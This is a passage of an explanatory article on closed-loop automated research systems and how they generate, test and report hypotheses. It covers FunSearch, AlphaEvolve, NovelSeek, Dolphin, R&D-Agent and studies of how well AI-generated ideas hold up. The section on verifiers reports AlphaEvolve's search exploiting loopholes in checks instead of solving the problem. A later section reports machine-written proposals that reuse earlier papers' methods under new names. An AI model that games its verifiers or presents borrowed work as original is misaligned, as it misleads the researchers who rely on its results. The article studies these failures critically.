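# Closed-loop automated research systems: how they generate, test and report hypotheses

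## What a closed research loop is

A closed-loop automated research system is software that proposes a hypothesis, runs an experiment to test it, and uses the result to choose what to try next. This last step closes the loop. A program that works through a fixed list of experiments is automated but open, because its results don't change the list. Most recent closed-loop systems run on language models, which are programs that have been trained on very large amounts of text and can write prose and code on request. Many of these systems also write a paper about their findings.

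A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it cannot run the code it writes or look at the output. An *agent* is a language model that chooses and carries out actions over many steps, such as running code or searching papers. The software that makes this possible is its *scaffold*. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, call this software a harness and list its parts: tools, memory, isolated environments for running code, permissions, checks and feedback channels. They argue that an agent's autonomy depends on the reliability of the harness as well as on the model's reasoning. A good result may therefore be due to the model, the scaffold or a check that filtered out bad results, and it is often hard to tell which.

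### One turn of the loop

In an invented example, a botanist has 3,000 labelled photographs of leaves from ten tree species and wants a program that names the species. Machine-learning researchers normally split such data into three parts. The program learns from the *training set*, here 2,000 photographs. Researchers use the *validation set*, another 500, to choose between versions of the program. The last 500 are the *test set*, which they don't use until they have chosen. The botanist also supplies a *baseline*, the existing method that a new one has to beat. Here it is a small neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many internal numbers to fit examples. It names the species correctly in 410 of the 500 validation photographs, or 82%.

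The agent begins with a hypothesis. Nearly all the training photographs show the leaf with its stem pointing down, so the network probably fails on leaves at other angles, and training it on randomly rotated copies should help. To test this, the agent plans to train the network with and without rotation, keep everything else the same, and compare the two on the validation set. It adds a few lines of code to the botanist's script, and the scaffold runs it. The first run crashes, so the scaffold passes the error message back to the model, which corrects the line. The second run finishes with 420 photographs right, or 84%.

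A *verifier* then judges the result. It can be a proof checker, a laboratory measurement, a test score, a person or another language model. Here it is a rule that the version with the higher validation score wins, so the agent keeps rotation. Most of the 80 remaining mistakes confuse two species whose leaves have the same outline and differ only in the teeth along the edge. That suggests the next hypothesis, that the photographs are too coarse to show the teeth. If rotation had made no difference, the agent would have pursued a different hypothesis. After twenty rounds, it measures the best version once on the test set and writes the report.

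Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, group these steps into four stages: observation and hypothesis, planning and execution, analysis, and finally synthesis and validation. They stress that agents can combine the stages flexibly, and real systems do arrange them quite differently.

The untouched test set is needed to separate real improvements from luck, because a loop that keeps whatever scores highest selects for both. With 500 photographs and a true accuracy of 82%, chance typically moves the score by about 1.7 percentage points (one standard error, the square root of 0.82 × 0.18 / 500), so a gain of ten photographs is weak evidence. The agent also tries twenty ideas. If none of them changed the true accuracy and their scores varied independently, the best would still score about 85% on average. Scores on the same photographs tend to move together,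 which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

A higher score on fresh data can show that the change helped without showing that the agent's hypothesis about angles was correct. Rotated copies also give the network more varied images to learn from, which might have raised its accuracy even if every leaf in the test set pointed stem down.

### Ancestors that came with a check

Closed research loops predate language models. Ross King's group built a Robot Scientist for yeast genetics and described it in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004). The software used a logical model of how yeast makes certain amino acids. A laboratory robot grew strains that each lacked a gene, and the software ruled out hypotheses about that gene based on whether the strain grew on a given mix of nutrients. The software's strategy for choosing the next experiment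 was competitive with human performance. It cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

Adam, the successor, looked for the genes responsible for certain chemical reactions in yeast that biologists knew about but had not yet linked to genes. In 2009 *The Automation of Science* reported that Adam had formed and tested 20 such hypotheses, and that 12 with no earlier evidence behind them passed a standard significance test. The researchers also purified the proteins from three of the genes and confirmed by hand that they catalyse the predicted reaction. The University of Cambridge (2009) announced that manual experiments had confirmed the hypotheses as both new and correct, which slightly overstates the result. For six of the 20, the team itself found strong evidence already in the literature. Adam's growth measurements tested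 whether a hypothesis was true, but its check for novelty was much weaker because its database was incomplete, so it had treated those six as open questions.

Computer scientists meanwhile closed a loop with no laboratory in it. Automated machine learning is the search, by program, for the learning method and settings that suit a dataset. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, let a single search range over 39 methods for sorting data into categories, together with their settings. It looks for

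$$A^*_{\lambda^*} \in \operatorname*{argmin}_{A^{(j)},\,\lambda}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal{L}\big(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\,D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\,D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\big)$$

Here A is a learning method, λ its settings, and L the share of mistakes it makes on one validation portion of the data after training on the rest. The sum averages over k different ways of splitting the data. The formula defines both the search and the check. After each trial, the software updates a statistical model of which settings tend to do well and uses it to pick the next trial. This is a complete closed loop, although each "hypothesis" is only one option from a set that people defined beforehand.

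FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), uses a language model in this kind of loop. The model wrote short programs, and the system ran them and scored their output with an "evaluate" function that a person had supplied. The system discarded programs that ran too long or gave invalid output, and put high-scoring ones back into the prompt, two at a time, for the model to improve on. The researchers applied it to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest collection of points, in a grid with three values per coordinate, such that no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions FunSearch found a collection of 512, larger than any known before. A short program can check those 512 points without relying on the model. The results took around a million samples from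 the model and, as far as the researchers could tell, did not depend much on which model they used.

AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, rewrites whole files of code. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) found that performance rose as the underlying language model improved. Using Gemini 2.0 models on more than 50 mathematical problems, the system matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. The user still has to supply the function that scores candidates.

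The verifier that checks a system's results can have loopholes. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and concluded that the choice of verifier was critical. Some problems call for a function that stays positive everywhere. A verifier that tests this only at separate points can miss negative values between them, and the search exploited loopholes of this sort instead of solving the problem. The researchers also guided the system more than the word "autonomous" suggests. On one geometric problem, it matched the best known constructions only after they told it that constructions of that size were possible.

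### The search without the check

All these systems paired a search with a check that gave a definite answer, such as whether a yeast strain grows or whether a set of points contains a line. As Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents*, general research agents inherited the search capability without the verification. Nobody has written an evaluate function that tests whether an idea is new and its explanation is right.

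Their survey, published in August 2026, supports this with counts. They screened 125 papers found in searches up to June 2026 and coded 24 working systems by recording what the full text of each system's papers disclosed. A second person then re-coded ten of the systems on some of the same points.

| What the system discloses | Share of 24 systems | Agreement of second coder |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 83% (20) | 90% (released materials as a whole) |
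| Prompts | 71% (17) | as above |
| Seeds or execution traces | 38% (9) | as above |
| How it selected the reported result | 67% (16) | 60% |
| Any method for checking novelty | 38% (9) | 60% |

A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, and an execution trace is a log of what the agent did. Without them, a reader who has all the code may still be unable to reproduce the run behind a paper. The contrast between the first and third rows is the survey's most reliable finding, because both rows fall under the label on which the coders mostly agreed. It does not show whether the code works, because Ding and colleagues did not try to run it.

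They ask readers to treat the novelty and selection figures as directional, which seems right. The second coder read only the abstracts, so the agreement rates measure how repeatable the labels are, not whether the full-text reading was correct. With 24 systems, reclassifying one shifts any percentage by about four points.

### Mechanical and externally validated loops

Nine of the 24 systems close the loop, and the survey sorts them by what determines the next step. A loop is *externally validated* if something outside the system, such as a physical measurement or an independent checker, determines whether a result changes the next hypothesis. It is *mechanical* if the system's own score determines this.

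The leaf classifier's loop is mechanical. The agent keeps a change if it raises the score, and nothing outside the system ever tests the agent's hypothesis about angles. To validate the loop externally, someone would have to photograph the same leaves at controlled angles, and the agent would have to keep or drop its hypothesis based on the result before the next round.

Ding and colleagues class seven of the nine as mechanical. The developers of an eighth, Claw AI Lab, assert that it has a closed loop, but the material they released does not show the feedback working. The ninth, CAMEO, searches for new materials and contains no language model. In *On-the-fly closed-loop materials discovery via Bayesian active learning*, Kusne, Yu and colleagues (2020) used it to explore mixtures of germanium, antimony and tellurium for optical memory. After each X-ray measurement, the software re-ranked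 its candidate maps of which crystal structure forms at which mixture, and used the result to choose the next mixture. It found the best of 177 mixtures in 19 rounds, which took about 10 hours, while measuring all of them would have taken more than 90 hours. An expert took part in every round, turning raw optical data into the number that the search needed, so a system can have external validation with people still involved. It can also have external validation without being open, since the survey codes CAMEO as having released no code, seeds or traces.

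The timing of the check also matters. ChatBattery, a language-model system for battery materials, ends with a laboratory synthesis. The survey does not count the system as an externally validated loop, because the synthesis confirms a final candidate and does not influence the earlier rounds.

That leaves no language-model system in the sample with one. This finding is tentative because it depends on the coding of autonomy levels, on which the second coder agreed only half the time. It also doesn't cover FunSearch or AlphaEvolve, which are not among the 24. Ding and colleagues discuss them separately as cases with built-in verification.

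A mechanical loop can still be reliable. FunSearch is guided only by a score, but that score measures exactly what is claimed, since a valid set that scores 512 is a cap set of size 512. Problems arise when the claim goes beyond what the score measures, as it did with the leaves and as it usually does when a system writes a paper explaining why its method works.

### Why the subject is usually machine learning

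A single experiment of Adam's could last five days, and CAMEO needed time at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. A machine-learning experiment is a program, so an agent can write it, run it and read the result many times a day without anyone handling a sample. Novikov and colleagues say that their reliance on automatic scoring rules out tasks that need manual experiments, and one of their illustrations is an image classifier much like the botanist's. Outsiders can also, in principle, re-run the work, which is why Ding and colleagues centred their survey on computational research. Their count of 19 machine-learning systems out of 24 therefore doesn't measure how common such systems are.

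Even within computing, developers have set their systems different targets. In NovelSeek, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory renamed InternAgent in 2025, an idea succeeds when its code beats a baseline on the task's own measure. R&D-Agent, from Microsoft, aims for high scores in data-science competitions like those on the website Kaggle. CodeScientist, from the Allen Institute for AI, produces candidate discoveries, which are results it reports as new and true. Its developers counted a candidate as a success if it held up when people reviewed the write-up and the code. The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI, aims to produce a finished paper that satisfies an automated reviewer, a language model prompted to score papers as a conference referee would. It is the only one of the four in the survey's sample, and the survey classes its loop as mechanical.

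## How hypotheses are generated and made testable

In most of these systems, a hypothesis is a proposed change to a program, plus a reason to expect it to help. The NovelSeek paper gives an unusually detailed account of how its system arrives at one, starting from a user's description of the task and usually the code of the baseline to beat. CodeScientist instead recombines research papers with working pieces of code, and R&D-Agent has a reasoning step that proposes the next change to a competition entry.

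*InternAgent* (2025) describes a system that the NovelSeek team tested on 12 tasks. The system used GPT-4o to survey papers and write ideas, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write code. Newer models have since surpassed both.

### From fifty papers to five ideas

NovelSeek divides the work among several agents. A survey agent turns the task description into combinations of keywords, searches scholarly databases with them, and scores each abstract for relevance between 0 and 1. It reviews 50 papers in all. It can also download full texts and take new search terms from them, which helps once an idea has its own technical vocabulary. Another agent reads the baseline code and summarises what each part does. If the user supplies no code, it looks for some on GitHub.

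An idea agent takes all this material and writes 15 ideas. It runs at a high "temperature", a setting that makes a language model's output more varied. An assessment agent then scores each idea from 0 to 10 on five dimensions:

- **coherence**: whether the idea is logically consistent
- **credibility**: whether it fits existing knowledge
- **verifiability**: whether an experiment could test it
- **novelty**: how original it is
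- **alignment**: whether it serves the research goal

The overall score is a weighted sum,

$$S = \sum_{d=1}^{5} w_d\, s_d$$

where $s_d$ is the score on one dimension and $w_d$ is the weight that the system gives it. The assessment agent also writes out its reasons, and these feed into the next step.

The idea agent now rewrites each idea into three new versions, drawing on the criticism and on further papers. The system keeps the five best, while trying to avoid near-duplicates, and repeats the process for up to four rounds. If all four rounds run, the agent writes 45 versions in the first round and 15 in each of the other three, so the final five ideas come from 90 rewrites.

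One task was to predict the yield of a chemical reaction, meaning how much product it gives. An early idea used the graph of a molecule, its atoms and bonds, to guide a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. Later versions added more specific chemical descriptors, then a mechanism linking the graph to a text description of the reaction, then a layered architecture. The team presents these changes as steady improvement, though they also made the ideas more complicated and therefore harder to test.

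A person can comment on one or more ideas, typically after the system has selected the high-scoring ones. In the team's example, the system proposes better algorithms for outlining structures in medical images, and an expert directs it to the problem of varied tissue types. This feedback is optional, and an agent can supply it instead. NovelSeek has not run any experiments by this point, so the ranking is based entirely on judgements, mostly from a language model.

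### From a short idea to a running experiment

An idea of a few sentences lacks the detail a coding agent needs, so a method agent expands it into a detailed procedure, using the task description, the baseline code and the literature. The method agent then criticises and revises the procedure once. The coding agent implements the revised procedure using Aider, a coding assistant, when the baseline is a single file, and OpenHands, a more elaborate platform, when the code spans many files. If the program crashes, the coding agent reads the error message and the surrounding code and tries to fix the problem, up to four times.

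After the program runs, the agent compares its score with earlier results and plans the next version. It gets up to five runs with Aider or three with OpenHands. In the team's example, the task is to recognise objects from three-dimensional point clouds. The agent first tried a new way of grouping neighbouring points and a network built on those groups, and reported a 0.5% improvement in accuracy. Strengthening the attention mechanism brought a reported 1.2% improvement, and a further round of changes brought 1.6%. The agent then added spatial attention and a new term to the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce, and accuracy fell by 0.8%. It removed both additions, changed the training schedule, and finished with a 2.1% improvement.

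An ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its contribution, suggests that this re-planning improves results. The best image classifier reached 83.3% accuracy with re-planning and 81.6% without it, against a baseline of 81.2%. With re-planning, five of ten ideas beat the baseline instead of two. Reaction yield and sentiment classification of film reviews also improved, but by less.

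As the team describes the experiments, the four rounds of idea evolution finish before any code runs. Results then change only how the agent implements its ideas. The loop is closed, but narrower than in the leaf example, where a failed hypothesis would have led to a different one.

An experiment that runs may still fail to test the hypothesis. Ding and colleagues argue that systems which check for testability mostly check whether a hypothesis is specific and tied to something measurable, and rarely check whether the planned comparison could distinguish it from its rivals. If an agent changes several things at once, a gain does not show that its idea worked. ADAGT, NovelSeek's best method for reaction yield, combines text and graph descriptions of molecules, a new attention mechanism, and a rule for freezing parts of the network during training, so its score cannot show which of these helped.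 The 3D example is better in this respect, although the agent still changed two or three things per round.

One way to check a plausible hypothesis is to automate attempts to refute it. Ding and colleagues highlight Popper, a 2025 system that designs and runs a sequence of statistical tests against a hypothesis. This only works for hypotheses that someone can test now with available data.

### What NovelSeek's ideas achieved

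The team tested ten ideas on each of 12 tasks. Of the 120 ideas, 81 produced a program that ran, and 55 beat the baseline. The tasks included work on enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that raise the activity of genes, and image segmentation, which means labelling every pixel of a picture with the object it belongs to.

| Task | Measure | Baseline | Average of the ideas that improved | Best idea | Time |
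|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction yield | Share of variation in yields explained (R²) | 27.6% | 33.5% | 35.4% | 12 hours |
| Enhancer activity | Correlation with measured activity | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 4 hours |
| Image segmentation | Average overlap with the true regions | 78.8% | 80.1% | 81.0% | 30 hours |

The headline figures come from the best of ten ideas, and the averages leave out every idea that failed. The team does not mention separate data for choosing the best idea. For segmentation, they describe only 1,464 training images and 1,449 validation images, so they probably used the same images to choose the best idea and to score it. This favours lucky results for the same reason as in the botanist's twenty rounds.

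The paper gives two baseline figures for the reaction-yield result, 27.6% and 24.2%. These are the best and the average of the same five repeated runs, in which the baseline scored as low as 20.0%. ADAGT's best run scored 35.4%, and its average was 34.8%. The abstract reports the 7.8-point gain between the best runs. The gain between the averages is larger, at 10.6 points, so reporting the best runs did not exaggerate the improvement here.

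However, the gain depends heavily on the amount of training data. These runs trained on 60 of the dataset's 5,760 reactions. With 100 reactions, the baseline averaged 35.5% and ADAGT 38.7%, reducing the gain to 3.2 points. Forty more labelled reactions therefore helped the baseline about as much as NovelSeek's idea did. Another NovelSeek method, GAT, averaged 34.1% with 60 reactions, so it is also unclear whether ADAGT needed its particular combination of parts.

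The language models cost little. The team estimates about $0.60 per idea for idea generation and $0.40 to $1.20 per run for coding. They also give a total of $3 per session, which at those prices would cover roughly one idea with several runs. Training the resulting programs took from 0.1 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics chip, for time-series forecasting to 192 hours for a model that answers questions about geometric figures.

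### Dolphin, and what came after

NovelSeek's main comparison is with Dolphin, an earlier system from an overlapping group of researchers (Yuan, Yan and colleagues, 2025). Dolphin has a simpler generator and a wider loop. It retrieves 50 papers, has a language model score their relevance from 1 to 10, and discards those below 8. Then it writes 20 ideas. To remove repeats, it converts each idea's summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and rejects any idea whose similarity to an accepted one exceeds 0.8, where 1 means identical. A language model then searches for related papers and decides whether each remaining idea is new.

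Unlike NovelSeek, Dolphin uses its results to choose new ideas. It adds successful ideas to the prompt for the next round and filters out new ones that resemble past failures. In a three-round test, the share of working ideas that beat the baseline rose from 2 of 7 to 3 of 6, then held at 4 of 8. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that feedback improves the ideas. The result is encouraging, but the counts are so small that one success more or less would noticeably change the share in any round.

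On the nine tasks that both systems could attempt, NovelSeek got 62 of 90 ideas to run, and 46 of them beat the baseline. Dolphin got 37 to run, and 18 beat the baseline. Among the ideas that ran, the success rate was 74% for NovelSeek and 49% for Dolphin. The NovelSeek team credits the detailed method step for much of NovelSeek's advantage.

On three tasks, Dolphin's best and average scores in the comparison with NovelSeek are identical to those Yuan and colleagues had published months earlier, using 40 ideas per task and DeepSeek-V2.5 as the coding model. If the NovelSeek team reused those figures, Dolphin had four times as many attempts as NovelSeek but an older coding model. Some of NovelSeek's lead could then be due to Claude, its coding model, rather than its way of generating ideas.

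The team also tried two other systems on reaction yield and image classification. AI-Scientist-v2, the successor to The AI Scientist, produced no usable result on either. AI-Researcher, from the University of Hong Kong, scored below both baselines even with NovelSeek's code templates. The team argues that both systems make too little use of information about the task, such as the existing code. That is plausible, but weaker tuning may also have contributed, since developers rarely tune a rival's system as carefully as their own.

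*InternAgent-1.5* (February 2026), from the same laboratory, describes a successor to this system. It adds a memory of past experiments, so that results can influence later ideas, and a search that combines elements from different lines of work. The successor was compared with its predecessor on six of the original tasks and beat it on all of them, with gains ranging from slight on reaction yield (36.6% against 35.4%) to large on enhancer activity (0.91 against 0.79). On four new tasks, its gains over baseline methods from recent AI papers were modest. For example, accuracy on a reasoning test rose from 70.9% to 72.5%.

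The successor's developers also disclose that people had first merged the baseline code for each of the six tasks into a single file, because the original coding agent could not handle more than one. The 2025 paper had listed one of those tasks, predicting how cells respond to genetic changes, among the multi-file tasks that NovelSeek could handle by itself.

The successor adds physical measurements in a protein-engineering task. It designs variants of a fluorescent protein, automated equipment makes them and measures their brightness, and the measurements go back to the design step. If this works as described, the loop is externally validated rather than only mechanical, which Ding and colleagues did not find in any language-model system in their sample.

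### Promise before execution, results after

Because running experiments takes resources, NovelSeek tests only the few ideas that a model rates highly on a five-part score. The value of the procedure therefore depends on whether those ratings predict results.

For each of four tasks, the NovelSeek team asked five reviewers with experience at major conferences to rate 20 ideas from NovelSeek and 20 from AI-Scientist-v2. NovelSeek's ideas scored higher on all four tasks, with overall ratings between 4.05 and 5.85 against 2.95 to 4.40, on a scale where 4 is a borderline rejection and 5 a borderline acceptance. The team calls this a comparison of novelty, but the reviewers rated soundness, contribution and overall quality, and didn't score novelty separately. They also rated proposals rather than results.

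The best evidence on how proposals fare when carried out comes from *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from human researchers. The new study tested whether those ideas also led to better research. The researchers randomly assigned each of 43 experts in natural language processing an idea to carry out, 19 from people and 24 from the agent, without revealing its source. The experts spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know the source, wrote 181 reviews.

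| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before execution, reviewers scored the machine ideas higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Once the ideas were executed, the machine ideas' scores fell more than those of the human ideas on every measure, and all four of these differences were statistically significant. The human ideas finished ahead on all four measures, but this reversal is much less certain, because none of the final differences was significant when each idea was counted once. Some become significant if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but several reviews of the same project are not independent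 evidence. The study therefore shows that the machine ideas' early advantage disappeared, but it is only weak evidence that they were worse.

Si and colleagues checked whether the experts had spoiled the machine ideas while carrying them out. The experts made about three changes per idea in both groups, all to experimental details such as datasets and not to the proposed method. The agent tended to propose studies with human participants that were too expensive, and in six projects the expert replaced these with automatic scoring. Leaving out those six projects did not change the conclusion.

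The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Reviewers of a proposal often assumed that the method would work, and one wrote that an idea would be exciting "if the experiments show significant improvements". Reviewers of a finished project could see whether it had worked, and also noticed missing baselines, weak measures and high computing costs. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which maps the reasoning of published studies, accordingly attributes the gap to both the ideas and the judges. Scores before execution correlated only weakly with scores afterwards, and for machine-generated ideas the correlation for excitement scores was moderately negative.

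All the ideas were for new ways to prompt language models, because these take few resources to try, so the gap could be larger or smaller in other fields. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models may well propose better ideas. The finding about reviewers should hold for longer, since it concerns how little people can tell from a proposal.

### Borrowed and repetitive ideas

The fall in novelty scores from 5.78 to 4.73 is surprising at first, because running an experiment doesn't change whether anyone has had the idea before. One possible reason is that reviewers don't search very hard for a proposal's sources. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts a set of 50 machine-written documents and told them to assume plagiarism and look for it. Thirty-six were new proposals generated with Si and colleagues' published code, four were examples that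 group had shown in its earlier study, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist.

The experts rated each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method of one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that a large part came from two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the supposed sources' authors to confirm. Twelve of the 50 documents (24%) received a confirmed 4 or 5. The figure was 36% when Gupta and Pruthi included cases where they could not reach the authors. Three of The AI Scientist's ten papers were among the confirmed cases.

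One proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", matched a 2023 paper on estimating how confident a language model is. Each part of the proposed method appeared in the paper under another name. For example, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" was a "resonance graph" in the proposal. The paper's authors confirmed the match, which the experts in the earlier study had not noticed.

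The 24% is hard to interpret because Gupta and Pruthi did not give the experts any human-written proposals for comparison, and people also reinvent existing methods without citing them. Telling the experts to presume plagiarism may have made them stricter, and in four cases the source authors lowered the score by two points or more. But the experts had limited time, and the percentage leaves out any copying whose source nobody found. The individual matches are stronger evidence than the percentage because anyone can compare the documents.

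The proposal-writing code has its own novelty check, which searches a database of papers, picks the ten most similar, and asks a language model whether any is substantially the same. This removes only about 1% of proposals. To find out why such checks miss so much, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. A model given both the copy and its source recognised the match about 89% of the time, but when it had to find the source through a database search, the rate fell to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o. The commercial service Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar found none of the 36 copies tried on them. The difficulty is therefore mainly in finding the source paper rather than comparing it with the copy. Every item in the test was a copy, so the figures don't show how often these checks would wrongly reject an original idea.

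Novelty scores assigned by a model may be unreliable. In Dolphin's tests, for example, GPT-4o both wrote the ideas and judged their novelty. When the system had well-chosen papers to read, 19 of 20 ideas passed as novel, compared with 8 of 20 when it had none. The papers may have made the ideas more original, or only harder for GPT-4o to match to existing work.

Ding and colleagues (2026) point out that an idea's distance from the papers a system retrieved shows only that it doesn't duplicate those papers, not that it is right. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews concentrate on technical validity and cover novelty less than experts' reviews do. Some newer benchmarks avoid relying on opinion by hiding a recent paper and testing whether an agent can arrive at its findings. On one of these, ResearchClawBench, the best agents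 passed only about 20% of the time. Such tests can't assess an idea that nobody has had yet, which is the kind a research system is supposed to produce.

The novelty score in NovelSeek's successor measures something else again. It is

$$\text{nov}(c) = 1 - \max_{x \in G}\, \text{sim}(c, x)$$

where c is a candidate research objective, G is the set of directions the system has already explored, and sim is the similarity of their meanings. A high score means that the system hasn't tried something like this before. Other people may have.

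The formula is meant to reduce repetition, which is a problem in its own right. The agent in Si and colleagues' original study wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, of which about 200 were distinct. Gupta and Pruthi generated 500 per topic with the same code and got 138 distinct ideas. Even after duplicates were removed, the titles of machine proposals varied only about three-quarters as much as those of human papers on the same topics, though Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that titles are only a rough guide to content. Asking a model for more ideas is evidently a poor way to get variety, which is why NovelSeek and Dolphin both filter for it.

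### Debate, tournaments and human choice

Some systems make ideas compete. Google's AI co-scientist, a 2025 system for biomedical hypotheses, has agents propose, debate and revise hypotheses, then compares them in pairs. It ranks them with Elo ratings, a chess system in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. VirSci, which simulates a team of scientists who criticise each other's proposals, reportedly produces more novel ideas than a single agent does. The rationale is that comparing two ideas is easier than scoring one in isolation, and that criticism exposes flaws an idea's author would miss.

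Ding and colleagues object that the judge is usually still a language model. A tournament makes a ranking more consistent, but if the judge favours persuasive writing, the ranking will consistently favour persuasive ideas. Si and colleagues' results support this objection. Their agent ranked its proposals through a tournament with five rounds of pairwise comparisons, and its ideas also impressed human experts, but those ideas lost their lead when other experts carried them out. The strongest evidence for the co-scientist comes from outside the tournament, in laboratory experiments that supported some of its hypotheses.

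Human votes could replace the model's. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes a platform where experts compare anonymous outputs in pairs and their votes set the Elo ratings. Other designers leave the ideas to people from the start. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Agent Laboratory, a system that automates experiments and report writing, is meant to complement human ideas rather than replace them. But the experts in Si and colleagues' study rated untested proposals too highly, and an expert who picks the most exciting idea from a list has no obvious advantage over them.

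A person is better placed to choose a hypothesis after each round of experiments. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent proposes hypotheses based on the findings so far, and a scientist selects, edits or replaces one. Other agents then carry out the work. Before choosing, the scientist can question a separate agent with access to the full record of code and results. A run steered by an expert beat an autonomous one at predicting the effects of protein mutations and produced a model that outperformed all but one of 106 published baselines.

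Queen and colleagues' results give mixed support to their conclusion that scientists should keep control of the direction of research. In classifying variable stars, the system chose its own hypotheses and beat a model built on expert-designed features, with a balanced accuracy of 86.2% against 83.6%. The protein result compares one steered run with one autonomous run, so luck could explain part of the difference. Much of their argument for human direction also relies on studies of ideas generated by older models, including the study by Si and colleagues.

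Si and colleagues suggest using the results of experiments to improve the ideas, either by feeding them back directly or by training a model to predict which ideas will work. A system needs such a predictor more when each experiment takes more compute. Time-series forecasting took NovelSeek a tenth of a GPU-hour, so it could run every idea and ignore the scores. The geometry task took 192 GPU-hours. Of the ten ideas tested on that task, five ran and one beat the baseline, by half a point.

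## How a system searches over many experiments

NovelSeek gives each idea at most five runs. R&D-Agent, Microsoft's system, runs about 46 experiments on a single problem in 12 hours, and most of them modify a program from an earlier experiment. It must repeatedly choose which program to build on, what to change, and when to stop exploring and refine what it has. *R&D-Agent* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it does this. The paper first appeared in May 2025, and a much fuller version, with a new design and new results, followed in October.

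### Seventy-five old competitions

On Kaggle, organisations post a dataset and a question, and teams compete to submit the best predictions. OpenAI's benchmark *MLE-bench* tests agents on 75 finished Kaggle competitions. The agent receives the data and instructions, writes and trains a program, and submits its predictions. The *any-medal rate* is the share of competitions in which its entry would have earned at least a bronze medal on the original leaderboard. Bronze requires finishing in the top 40% in a competition with fewer than 250 teams, and in the top 10% in one with 1,000 or more.

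MLE-bench sorts its competitions by how long an experienced engineer would need to write a basic solution, excluding training time. There are 22 of low complexity (under two hours), 38 of medium complexity and 15 of high complexity (over ten hours). Many developers report results only for the 22 low-complexity competitions, a subset known as MLE-bench Lite. When OpenAI introduced the benchmark, its own o1-preview model had the best result, 16.9%, using a scaffold called AIDE.

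### The task and the loop

Yang and colleagues write the agent's task as an optimisation problem:

$$x^\star = \operatorname*{argmax}_{x \in S}\ M(x;\,D_{\text{test}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{time}(x) \le T$$

x is a program, S is the set of programs the agent could write, and M is the competition's measure, such as accuracy. T is the time limit, which includes the time spent running the programs. The agent cannot calculate M on the test data, so it has to guide its search by M(x; D_dev), the program's score on the development data. The botanist's agent had the same limitation when it compared leaf classifiers on the validation photographs.

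R&D-Agent keeps a record G of everything it has tried. The record starts empty, and the system repeats seven steps until the time runs out:

1. π ← Plan(G, elapsed time, T). It sets guidelines for this round, based on the record and the time left.
2. N ← SelectParents(G, π). It picks the earlier program or programs to build on.
3. c ← Memory(G, π). It gathers ideas and results that might help.
4. i ← Reason(c, N, π). A language model turns this material into one idea.
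5. x ← Develop(i, N). A language model writes the program and debugs it.
6. s ← Evaluate(x). The system runs the program and records its validation score.
7. G ← G ∪ {(N, i, x, s)}. It adds the parents, idea, program and score to the record.

At the end, Submit(G) picks one program as the entry. A "research agent" handles the first four steps and a "development agent" handles the next two, so the two agents can run on different models.

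Because the record starts empty, nothing the system learns in one competition carries over to the next. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) extends R&D-Agent with a persistent memory of past cases and a small language model that can run locally.

### Chains, trees and populations

Agents differ most visibly in step 2. The simplest option is a chain, in which each program builds on the last one that worked. MLE-STAR, a 2025 agent, uses a chain. It switches off parts of its program to find the one that matters most, writes several replacements for that part, and keeps the one with the best score. A chain improves quickly but cannot easily recover from a poor start.

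AIDE grows a tree. Every program is a node, and the agent can go back to an old one and start a new branch from it. AIDE's search is greedy, meaning that it favours whichever program scores best so far. ML-Master, another 2025 agent, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which deliberately spends part of its time on neglected branches. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as Gradient*, who belong to the same Microsoft group as the R&D-Agent team, give the rule for their own version. From program n, the search takes the branch a with the highest value of

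$$U(n,a) = Q(n,a) + c\,\frac{\sqrt{N(n)}}{1 + N(n,a)}$$

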